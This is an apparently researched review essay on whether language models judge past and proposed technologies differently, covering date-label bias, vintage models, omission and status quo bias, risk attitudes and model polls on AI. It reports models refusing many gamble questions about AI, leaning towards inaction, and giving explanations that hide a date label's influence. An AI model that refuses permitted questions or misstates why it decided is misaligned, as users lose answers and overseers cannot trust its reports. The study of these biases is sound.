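Dates can affect a model's judgment even when there is no outcome to remember. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six older models to choose the better of two texts. They gave the texts invented labels, old (1950) for one and new (2025) for the other, then swapped the labels and asked again. A model that judged only the writing would have made the same choice both times.

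The experiment used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. The models tended to pick whichever text had the newer label. Swapping the labels changed how often GPT-4o picked the first text by 30 percentage points on factual answers and 16 on creative writing. The shift on creative writing ranged from 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku.

Preferring newer factual answers is partly justified, because an explanation of genetics from 1950 is likely to be out of date. Preferring newer stories is harder to defend. Both preferences are the opposite of longevity bias, which would favour the older text. If models also preferred newer technologies, they would judge the consortium's system more favourably and the loom more harshly, but judging prose is a very different task from judging technologies.

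On factual answers, four of the six models never mentioned the dates in their explanations. Gemma 3 27B mentioned them in 46 per cent of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57 per cent, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, no model mentioned the dates in more than 5 per cent of its explanations. Asking a model why it approves of the looms is therefore a poor way to find out whether the date influenced it.

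### Telling a model to forget

A simpler approach is to tell the model to answer as if it knew nothing after a certain date. Li and colleagues tested this on forecasting questions in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026). According to Jia's summary, the instruction left a 52 per cent gap in performance between pretending not to know what happened and truly not knowing. Jia also cites a 2025 study by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, which also found that telling models to forget fails.

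Another 2025 study, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* by Gao and colleagues, found a problem that may matter more for technology. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts of this kind are especially unreliable when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. A model that has to answer as of 1820 can easily avoid mentioning railways, but keeping the growth of the 1850s from affecting its confidence that the looms will pay off may be much harder.

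Models readily accept a date they are given. When Jia attached false dates to the snapshots, 86 to 100 per cent of the answers from the most affected models mentioned the false year. Telling a model that the year is 1820 may therefore produce an answer that sounds as if it were written in 1820 but still relies on later events.

Models may fail to ignore a known outcome for a different reason than people do. People who try to ignore an outcome have at least some memory of not knowing it. A model learns about 1820 and 1900 in the same training process, so it has no earlier state of belief to return to.

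### Past decisions as precedents

A model knows how industrialisation turned out, and also that Britain allowed it. If models tend to repeat past decisions, the second fact alone could lead them to approve. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency. The study shows how models react to a past verdict when the facts stay the same. It does not test outcome bias, because "outcome" in the paper means the recorded decision to approve or deny a request, not whether that decision turned out well.

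Yao and colleagues tested models on 65 requests, such as refund and warranty claims, under paraphrased versions of nine real policies. They chose close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Each model decided each request after seeing three past cases nearly identical to it. The researchers varied the facts of those cases and the recorded decisions separately.

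In one request, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. With no past cases to refer to, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six tries. It then received a record of three weaker complaints, including one about a shower head that sprays slightly sideways. DeepSeek approved the new request in none of six tries when the record showed that those complaints had failed, and every time when it showed that they had succeeded.

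The table shows both effects across all the requests. The middle column gives the change in approvals when the recorded decisions switch from deny to approve. The last column gives the change when past cases that deserve approval replace ones that deserve denial, with no decisions recorded for either.

| Model | Effect of recorded approvals | Effect of more deserving past cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 points | −23.8 points |
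| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No clear effect | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | No clear effect | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No clear effect | −27.2 |

Instructions only partly reduced the label effect. DeepSeek's effect was 39.0 points in a new run without a warning. It fell to 21.8 when the prompt warned that past decisions might be wrong, and to 29.1 when it told the model not to rely on them. In another experiment with invented policies, letting the model reason in writing before it answered reduced the effect from 55.1 points to 37.5.

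The effect of the past cases' facts may be more relevant to hindsight asymmetry, because it appeared in every model and ran in the opposite direction. After seeing past cases of a flat with no water, DeepSeek described ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience. Strong past cases made the new one look weak, even when the past cases had succeeded. DeepSeek approved 51.5 per cent of requests without past cases, but only 40.0 per cent after seeing three that deserved approval and had received it.

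Mentioning the steam engine before asking about the consortium's system could work the same way. The proposal might look weak next to one of history's great successes, and the model would then approve of the past technology and reject the new one without any hindsight bias. The model might be correctly noticing what the proposal lacks, or the comparison might bias it toward a higher standard for approval. Yao and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

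Past approvals would probably have less influence on a new technology, because a power loom isn't a near-copy of a modern production system. When Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek past cases that resembled a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which could be chance. The effect of the facts shrank less, from −30.3 to −16.7. But all of these requests came with written rules, and there are none for deciding whether to approve an industrial revolution.

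### Choosing evidence from a finished case

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) studies medical diagnosis and uses "hindsight" in another sense. In the paper's foresight condition, a model has to ask for information step by step before making a diagnosis. In the hindsight condition, the model sees the complete case except for the correct diagnosis, picks out the most useful facts and puts them in order. A fresh run of the model then makes a diagnosis from those facts.

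In 181 cases from Ling's study, diagnoses based on facts chosen in hindsight were correct 73.5 per cent of the time after three rounds, compared with 33.1 per cent for diagnoses based on facts gathered in foresight. After 12 rounds, the figures were 77.3 and 52.5 per cent. These results show that models are better at recognising useful evidence than at finding it. The study doesn't measure hindsight bias, because the model never learns the correct diagnosis and never judges whether an earlier decision was reasonable.

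Ling's result suggests a risk in writing questions about the past. Part of the advantage came from seeing more facts, but when Ling matched the number of facts, diagnoses based on the facts selected with hindsight were still correct 63.0 per cent of the time after three rounds. Someone writing today about Britain in 1820 will tend to select the facts that turned out to matter, as Tawney complained that historians do. A model given those facts may then predict the result easily without using any knowledge of its own.

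### Models trained only on old text

If a model can't set aside what happened after a given date, researchers can train a vintage model only on text from before that date. Such a model could serve as a control in experiments on hindsight. Examples are Talkie-1930, TypewriterLM (which has a 1913 cutoff), and Ranke-4B.

| Model | Where its text ends | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 260 billion tokens |
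| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | Several versions, from 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens |

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe how they built TypewriterLM. Almost 98 per cent of its training text comes from scanned books in Harvard's library, and most of the rest from the British Library and the records of Parliament. They removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions, then trained the model from scratch.

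The harder step is teaching the model to answer questions, because developers usually do this with examples written by modern people or models. Luo and colleagues allowed each example answer to use only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". For the larger of their two training sets, a version of the 1913 model also wrote the questions. Luo and colleagues argue that Talkie's developers let in modern habits of language at this stage by using feedback from a modern model.

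Models trained on old text can still pick up information from after their cutoff date. Talkie can name the American president of 1936, although its text should end in 1930. TypewriterLM's output included the fact that Czechoslovakia had become a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a series of reports on mineral resources that began in 1882. The catalogue gave the first year of the series, so later volumes passed the date filter. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a legislative journal that began in 1789.

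Such leaks seem rare. Luo and colleagues tested several vintage models on 1,744 historical events. Even when answers didn't need the correct year, the models showed knowledge of at most 0.9 per cent of the events after their cutoffs. But the models' weak recall also keeps this figure low. When the year had to be correct, the best version of TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2 per cent of the events before 1913 that it could have read about, and Talkie recalled 34.5 per cent of those before its own cutoff.

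Asking a model about events can't detect every kind of leak. Luo and colleagues warn that modern social values could enter a model unnoticed. A model could know nothing about the later twentieth century and still have picked up that period's attitude to machines, which may matter more for its verdicts on technology than a stray fact about Czechoslovakia.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. One of its methods measures how much probability a model gives to a real answer from the period compared with wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions that call for a passage in the voice of a particular time and place, the vintage model Talkie favoured the real answer 24.9 per cent of the time, compared with 13.6 per cent for a model of the same size trained on modern web text. But when the models had to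 write their own answers, the vintage ones couldn't compete with commercial models. Researchers who want a written verdict therefore have to choose between a commercial model that knows what happened later and a vintage model that knows little of it but writes worse answers.

### Asking vintage models for judgments

Yakura and colleagues obtained moral verdicts from Talkie, a vintage model, but used them to study how well people could guess a model's answers. They adapted 12 items from old opinion surveys, including one about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can support the household. Talkie and GPT-5.5 rated each case good, bad or neither and gave a reason. Each of 240 people in the United States and Britain was assigned one of the models and tried to guess its answers.

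Before and after the task, participants rated how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. Dealing with Talkie, a voice from the past, evidently made participants think less well of people from that time. Their rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, compared with a fall from 5.54 to only 5.39 among those who dealt with GPT-5.5. Ratings of people today didn't change significantly in either group.

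The experiment doesn't show how Talkie typically responds on any issue, because Yakura and colleagues sampled each model repeatedly but kept only one answer per item, which had to be coherent, short and possible to guess. They also warn that such a model continues the writing that archives preserved, and that this writing overrepresents educated people. For example, a handloom weaver's opinion of the power loom was less likely to reach a library than a mill owner's.

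Luo and colleagues come closer to technology, but they asked their model, TypewriterLM, only for definitions. They chose nine words whose meanings changed during industrialisation, such as "train", "coach" and "railway". The model defined a train as a set of cars drawn by a locomotive, but a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses. These answers show that the model learned both industrial and older usage, but not whether it would have judged the railways worth their cost.

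Even a model trained on no text from after 1913 would judge the power loom with hindsight, because wages had been rising for decades by then. It could judge the aeroplane or the motor car with much less hindsight. Judging the loom without hindsight would require a model whose training text ends around 1820, but the earliest cutoff among the models that Luo and colleagues compare is 1875.

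## Do models favour inaction and existing arrangements?

A model could reject the consortium's system because it generally prefers inaction, existing arrangements or safe bets, regardless of what it has learned about industrialisation. In tests, models from 2024 leaned towards inaction in moral dilemmas. Tests of attachment to existing arrangements have given conflicting results. Most of the newest models accept a good gamble when given the odds. These tests used dilemmas, everyday choices and bets, so they are only indirect evidence of how models judge a disruptive technology.

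### Doing nothing in a moral dilemma

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans. People and models answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

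In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and they did so more often than people, who also show omission bias. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that they leaned this way whether or not acting would break a moral rule. For example, they tended to favour the status quo when asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health. This question resembles the consortium's request for permission, where omission bias and status quo bias both favour refusal.

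The models didn't always favour inaction. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, they favoured donating money or helping a competitor more than people did. Their preference for inaction may therefore apply mainly to acts that could hurt someone or that many people would object to, such as approving the consortium's system.

Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, found the same omission bias in reworded dilemmas and in everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. Most of the models, unlike people, were biased towards the word "no" as well as towards inaction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. A model gives contradictory advice if it answers "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether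 you should stay on the call rather than help.

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases. They tested a version that had only learned to predict text, one trained further as a chatbot, and one called Centaur, trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases, and they infer that the biases probably come from training models to be good chatbots.

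This result supports the idea that chatbot training, rather than human writing alone, could bias a model against new technology. The text-only version learned from an enormous amount of human writing without developing a strong omission bias. Further training doesn't always produce the bias, since Centaur didn't show it. But the comparison covers only one family of models from 2024, and it doesn't show which part of the chatbot training was responsible.

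### Asking the same question with two defaults

Researchers can separate a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome by changing what happens if nobody acts. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with 218 paired scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies in pain on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the model must say whether to have the friend go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether to stop the friend.

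A model that favours putting the deer down should answer yes to the first version and no to the second, and one that favours leaving it alive should do the reverse. Answering no both times leaves the deer alive in one version and dead in the other, so the only preference that fits both answers is for doing nothing. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias and two yeses as action bias. Because inaction always means answering no, their measure can't distinguish omission bias from a habit of saying no.

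They criticise the earlier study for using only 13 paired dilemmas, all about conflicts between good consequences and moral rules, and for covering few model families. They also object that the study took its dilemmas from research on people, with no explicit method for choosing them, and didn't test any remedy.

For their own method, Lee and colleagues started with 680 morally ambiguous scenarios from an existing collection. A model rewrote these as pairs, of which 657 were usable. Another model then answered each pair once from each of five moral philosophies, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Lee and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of the philosophies consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The table shows how often each model gave each pattern of answers.

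| Model | Inaction both times (%) | Action both times (%) | Same outcome both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
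| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0 | 1.8 | 76.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |

In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the larger model showed less omission bias than the smaller one. Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general rule, because the models differ in training as well as size. The results don't show whether the bias has faded over time, because the study didn't compare older and newer versions of similar models or include any of the strongest models of late 2026.

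These rates are higher than they would be for typical dilemmas, because the selection method favoured scenarios that bring out the bias. The eight models in the main group averaged about 30 per cent on the selected scenarios and 17 per cent on a random sample of all usable scenarios. The five models added later (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat, GLM-4.6 and Grok 4.3) averaged 16.6 and 7.5 per cent. No people answered the scenarios, so the study can't confirm that models have more omission bias than people.

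GPT-4o was one of the four models that usually endorsed inaction in the first study, but in the second it chose action both times slightly more often than inaction both times. The studies used different dilemmas and instructions, and developers also update models without changing their names. So a model's omission bias in one set of dilemmas may not reliably predict its answer about the consortium.

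If a model favours inaction, the wording of a question about technology could produce hindsight asymmetry even if hindsight plays no part. Suppose someone asks whether Parliament should have stopped the looms, which were already spreading, and whether a government should now permit the consortium's system. The model would answer no to both, recommending inaction each time, but it would appear to approve of the old technology and reject the new one.

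### Prompts that reduce the bias or make it worse

Lee and colleagues tried four ways of making their main eight models think before answering. The table gives the average results.

| Instruction | Inaction both times (%) | Action both times (%) | Same outcome both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 |
| Think step by step | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 |
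| Answer, argue for the opposite, then answer again | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, then answer again | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 |

Thinking step by step cut omission bias by 16 percentage points, but only about half of that reduction became consistent answers, and the rest became action bias. Stating a principle first helped on average, but it raised Llama 3.1 8B's omission bias from 49.1 to 89.6 per cent.

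The last instruction, which resembles the reversal test, nearly doubled the average rate of bias. Lee and colleagues suspect that when models commit to an answer early, they use their reasoning to defend it. Whatever the cause, asking a model to imagine the reversed case is a poor substitute for giving it both cases separately and comparing the answers.

### Direct tests of status quo bias

Early tests of status quo bias in models gave conflicting results. Experiments published in 2023 by the economist John Horton and colleagues found that models preferred the status quo. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in management decisions, with 1,000 tests for each bias. For most biases, the models erred in the same direction as people. Status quo bias was one of two exceptions, because on average the models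 preferred change.

Differences in instructions may explain some of the disagreement. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) found that GPT models reproduced people's preference for the status quo when told to act like humans, and exaggerated it when told to act with biases. Someone who asks a model how the public would react to the consortium's system might therefore get a more conservative answer than someone who asks what the model recommends.

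Prompts meant to remove such biases can also make models less accurate. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three older models instructions meant to correct a group of judgment biases, and the models' accuracy fell by 4.4 per cent. The group combined status quo bias with three others, including the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because of what one has already spent. The result therefore doesn't show how the instructions affected status quo bias alone.

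The best evidence on current models comes from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), which tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model received 32 everyday decisions between two options and estimated the probability that one option was better for the person involved.

Jhang varied three things that earlier tests had often mixed together: whether an option was the status quo, whether it was a default that someone had already filled in, and whether an adviser who knew the person's circumstances recommended it. In the prompt, the status quo and the default had been picked at random and switching was free, so neither gave any reason to prefer an option. If a model gives the first of two flats a 53 per cent chance of being better when that flat is the status quo, and a 50 per cent chance when the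 other flat is, the status quo effect is 3 percentage points.

None of Jhang's preregistered tests confirmed an effect of the status quo or the default. The adviser's recommendation had a large effect, so the models were not simply ignoring the added information. Jhang warns that the tests could have missed a small status quo effect.

The test also removed most of what makes existing arrangements attractive. A model could ignore a random label and still favour factories because they have lasted or because removing them would be costly. Jhang asked the models which option was better for someone else and didn't ask them to choose. The design didn't test for omission bias.

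It is therefore too early to say that newer models show less status quo bias. Jhang didn't test older versions of the same models, and the older models in the largest earlier study already leaned towards change.

The same paper has a clearer result on hindsight. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were told how an everyday situation had turned out, then asked to ignore this and estimate how likely that outcome had been. On average, they gave it a lower probability than when they hadn't been told the outcome, which is the opposite of hindsight bias. Older models given legal stories had shown strong hindsight bias. But an outcome stated in the prompt may be easier to discount than two centuries of history in the training text.

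### Taking a gamble when the odds are known

A model could also reject new technologies because it is risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured risk aversion by offering models a choice between a certain amount and a gamble with even odds. One gamble paid either 20 tokens or nothing, so its expected value was 10. A risk-neutral model should take the gamble when the certain amount is below 10 and refuse it when the amount is above 10, so a model that prefers a certain 8 tokens to the gamble is risk-averse.

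The researchers, from the think tank Rethink Priorities, also wrote realistic cases, including a choice between an experimental drought-resistant crop and a traditional variety. Most models were close to risk-neutral in almost all of these cases. The exception was Claude Opus 5, which was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only when investing teachers' pensions.

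Caution increased with the stakes, however. When the expected value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the discount that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash applied for risk grew from about 5 to 15 per cent. For GPT-5.6 Sol it grew from zero to about 8 per cent. If a new production system is equally likely to yield 50 or 150 units, its expected yield is 100, compared with a certain 90 from the existing system. An 8 per cent discount lowers the new system's value to 92, which is still enough to justify adopting it, while a 15 per cent discount lowers it to 85, which favours keeping the old one. Risk aversion of this size changes the decision only when the expected advantage is fairly small.

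How the bad result was described also mattered. Some models avoided the risk however the researchers rephrased the question if the case stated a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing if a figure fell too low. When the bad result was only a lower number, small changes in wording could change the choice. A model might therefore respond differently to a forecast that the skilled trade will disappear than to one that employment in it will fall by a certain percentage.

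Newer models are more neutral than older ones. Mikaelson and colleagues compared two generations of models in seven families, and in six of them the newer model chose the option with the higher expected value more consistently. Most of the older models could also calculate expected values, but they were more likely to choose against the result because of details in the story. If this extends to technology, a newer model given the odds should be less likely to reject the consortium's system merely because it is risky.

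But nobody can give a model reliable odds for the consortium. All the gambles had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues note that they didn't test small chances of extreme outcomes, which critics of new technologies often fear most.

### Whether the two studies of risk conflict

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) seems to disagree, because it found stable differences between models. The researchers gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. Participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. This distinguishes a model that rates the danger higher from one that acts more cautiously at the same rating.

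Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models' attitudes varied much less than people's and were close to the human average.

The two studies are mostly compatible. Sun and colleagues ranked the models against one another, while Mikaelson and colleagues measured how far each was from risk neutrality. Models can keep the same order while all staying close to neutral. The tasks also differ, since a model can calculate the value of a gamble with stated odds but has to judge the danger to a patient. Finally, the models in the first study were mostly older, from a time when details of the story had more influence on models' answers.

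Sun and colleagues describe risk attitude as a property that a model carries from one field to another, but Claude Opus 5's caution varied greatly between cases. Five models can keep the same ranking by caution across fields without each being equally cautious in all of them, so a model's attitude to investments is weak evidence about its attitude to machines that replace workers.

### What developers ask of their models

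Most of the written guidance on caution that developers give their models concerns the models' own actions. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to be especially careful before destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile then. Anthropic also lists a harm's severity and reversibility among the factors to weigh. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to limit side effects and make their actions easier to undo, for example by copying a file before editing it.

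A model can follow such rules and still think that a government should approve the consortium's system. Asking permission before deleting a database doesn't commit it to any view about automation. In the constitution, Anthropic similarly allows Claude to reach unconventional conclusions when reasoning about ethics but wants it to behave conventionally by default.

Anthropic writes in its guidance that it hopes Claude will respect what it inherits, including existing institutions and ways of life, which could encourage a preference for the status quo. But it also describes curing diseases and lifting billions of people out of poverty as goals AI could help reach, and says that excessive caution has real downsides. It would be hard to predict from the text alone whether Claude would favour or oppose a disruptive technology.

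Claude Opus 5's choices between gambles offer some indirect evidence about whether a model's caution about its own conduct carries over to its other judgments. In one case, an AI system could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making either 80 or 10. The gamble's expected value is 45, but Opus 5 chose the 14, explaining that human oversight catches its errors. Its largest shifts towards caution came in cases like this, about an AI's own autonomy, influence, energy and computing power. But the story made it more cautious in nine of the thirteen realistic cases. Only seven of the thirteen concerned AI, so at least two of the nine concerned human affairs. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why, and their results can't show whether Anthropic's guidance is the cause.

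Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer 70 per cent of the requests in the cases about AI and 33 per cent in those about people. In the autonomy case, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the certain option came first. Counting these refusals as rejections of a new technology would make the model look far more opposed to it than its answers showed.

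Guidance on neutrality could also create an apparent asymmetry. Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on them, and OpenAI asks its models to describe the significant views fairly. A model following this guidance might list arguments for and against the consortium's proposal but call the Industrial Revolution worthwhile, because it treats only the proposal as open to dispute.

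## What do models say about real technologies, past and proposed?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of hindsight asymmetry, in which models judge matched descriptions of a past and a proposed technology. The available evidence is indirect, mostly informal polls about real technologies and studies of how models assess AI. In most of it, models approve of both the old technology and the new one.

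### Two unanimous votes

Opper, a company that connects users to many AI models through one gateway, runs a public app called the AI Roundtable. *About the AI Roundtable* describes two formats. In a poll, each model answers once, without seeing the other answers and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that usually shape a chatbot's replies). In a debate, models that disagree after the first round see one another's votes and reasons and can change their votes. The questions usually come with fixed options, so a model can't just list the arguments on each side, which developers' guidance on contested topics might encourage.

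In 2026, six models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5 and Sonar Pro) answered Opper's *Was the Industrial Revolution a positive for the human race?*, and all voted yes. All of them pointed to the long-run rise in living standards, and five mentioned longer lives. None discussed what people could have known in the 1820s, but the question didn't require it, because it asked how industrialisation turned out. The votes therefore can't show whether the models would also call the decision to allow the looms wise.

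In Opper's *Should we pause the development of AI?*, the same six models all voted against a pause. All six argued that rival countries or less careful developers would continue anyway, and that a pause would delay AI's benefits. Kimi K2.5 added that safety researchers need access to increasingly capable systems, which is an argument for learning by using a technology. Sonar Pro dismissed the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, partly on the hindsight argument that development had continued "without catastrophe".

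At face value, the models favoured technology in both periods, the same pattern as approving of the power loom and letting the consortium go ahead. But a vote against pausing AI development does not necessarily show approval. AI development is already under way, whereas the consortium still needs permission, so a model that leans towards inaction would also vote against a pause, as would one that leans towards answering "no". Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could also oppose a pause that only careful developers would obey.

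The polls are also small. Each model voted only once, so the results don't show how consistently it would give the same answer. Newer models have since replaced most of the panel. Sonar Pro searches the web before it answers, so its votes partly reflect the pages it found. Models learn from much of the same writing and could share its biases, which may weaken Opper's suggestion that agreement among five models is a stronger signal than a single answer. Opper's *AI Roundtable stats* notes that voting with the majority shows that a model agreed with the group, not that it was right.

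### A pause compared with regulation that slows AI

Models look much more cautious in a poll by Qualia Garden, which asked 38 models and 839 people about regulation that slows AI. About 74 per cent of the models and 66 per cent of the people agreed to some degree, though far fewer models agreed strongly. On its own, this poll would suggest that most models support holding AI back, while Opper's would suggest that models oppose it.

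The two results are compatible. A model that favors AI advancing at four-fifths of its present speed should vote against a pause and agree with regulation that slows it. Four of the six models that rejected a pause called for regulation in the same answers. GPT-5.4 recommended that governments restrict high-risk capabilities and require testing and audits, which would probably slow some development. The answer format also matters, because a model can express mild agreement on a scale but not in a yes-or-no choice.

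This is a wording effect in a broad sense, since a pause and a slowdown are different policies. It makes hindsight asymmetry hard to test, because no one asked the models the equivalent questions about the past. The models said that industrialisation turned out well, but not whether Parliament should have paused the looms in 1820 or whether laws slowing their spread would have helped. A researcher who compared the vote on the Industrial Revolution with Qualia Garden's result could report that models praise past upheavals and favour restraining new ones, but that finding would disappear if the researcher used Opper's question instead of Qualia Garden's.

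Models also judge AI's effects differently when the question changes. Opper's *Will AI have a net negative or net positive impact on society?* is the closest match to the question about the Industrial Revolution, and all eight models on one panel voted "positive". That panel included GPT-3, a 2020 model, so its votes are a poor guide to current models. All three votes in Opper's *Would humanity be better off if AI had never been invented?* were "no".

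In Opper's *What kind of future will AI result in?*, however, three models chose a neutral future, three chose a mild dystopia, and none chose a utopia. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the options, because a model could predict that AI will do more good than harm and still reject "utopia" as too strong. But the wording can't explain the three votes for a mild dystopia. The six final votes also weren't independent, since Sonar Pro first voted for a mild utopia and switched to neutral after reading the other models' answers during the debate.

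### Whether AI is a special case

Models might favour AI for reasons that don't extend to other technologies. The companies that train them sell AI, and recent writing is full of enthusiasm for it. Such a bias could hide a general bias against new technologies.

*Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025) compared the attitudes of models and people to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could learn and apply knowledge across many fields as people do. Seven models answered 39 questions on three consecutive days around New Year 2024. The questions covered excitement, trust, jobs, social isolation and the risk of AGI dominating people. Three groups of 134, 132 and 71 people answered the survey in the following weeks. The table gives average scores from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive).

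| Respondents | Average attitude to AGI |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.11 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.96 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.78 |
| PPLX 70B | 3.55 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.52 |
| Bard | 3.32 |
| People, third sample | 3.09 |
| People, first sample | 3.07 |
| People, second sample | 2.75 |

Every model was more positive than every group of people. The people were roughly neutral, averaging 2.97 overall. Even the third group, recruited through an international community of futurists, was barely above the midpoint. But most participants were Serbian, and the first two groups came from university networks and were mostly young, so they don't represent people in general.

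Small differences between models mean little here, because a single model's score could change by as much over the three days. PPLX 70B, a version of Llama 2 70B with further training, scored 0.41 per question lower than Llama 2 70B, but its own total changed by 16 points, which is also 0.41 per question. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the extra training made its answers less enthusiastic. Bard's score changed by about 0.3 per question, more than the gap between Bard and the futurists.

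In *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, one of the researchers recalls that a student at an early talk thought commercial models looked more favourable to AGI than open ones. The published scores don't support this, because Mistral 7B, an open model, nearly tied with GPT-4, and Bard, Google's commercial chatbot, came last. The researcher also says the study did not show deliberate manipulation by any company.

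Attitude scores also have no correct answer. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) avoided this problem in two of its three experiments by asking models for checkable figures. It tested 11 models, most of them from 2025 and 2026.

In the first experiment, the models gave their top five recommendations for investments, fields of study, careers and new businesses. None of the 100 prompts mentioned AI, but 75 per cent of the lists included it, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of fields of study and business ideas, 61 per cent of career lists and 41 per cent of investment lists. Trabelsi and colleagues don't call this a bias, because nobody knows how often good advice should include AI. Every prompt also asked for the best or most promising options at present, and other research cited in the paper found that such wording makes models recommend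 AI more often.

The second experiment used American government records of 2,004 jobs, half of them related to AI. Trabelsi and colleagues matched the two halves on occupation, state, industry, year and pay level, among other things. Models overestimated the salaries of AI jobs by 11.0 per cent on average and those of the matched jobs by 3.5 per cent. In a follow-up with 495 pairs of jobs, the researchers swapped the titles and kept the other details the same. Giving a job the AI title raised the estimate by 10.2 per cent, although the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7 per cent more.

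To test whether models overrate anything that sounds high-tech, the third experiment compared degree and certificate programmes in AI with those in closely related fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. Models estimated how many qualifications each programme had awarded in a year, and they overestimated the figure by about 28 per cent more for AI (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 46). All 11 models favoured AI in both the salary and the programme estimates.

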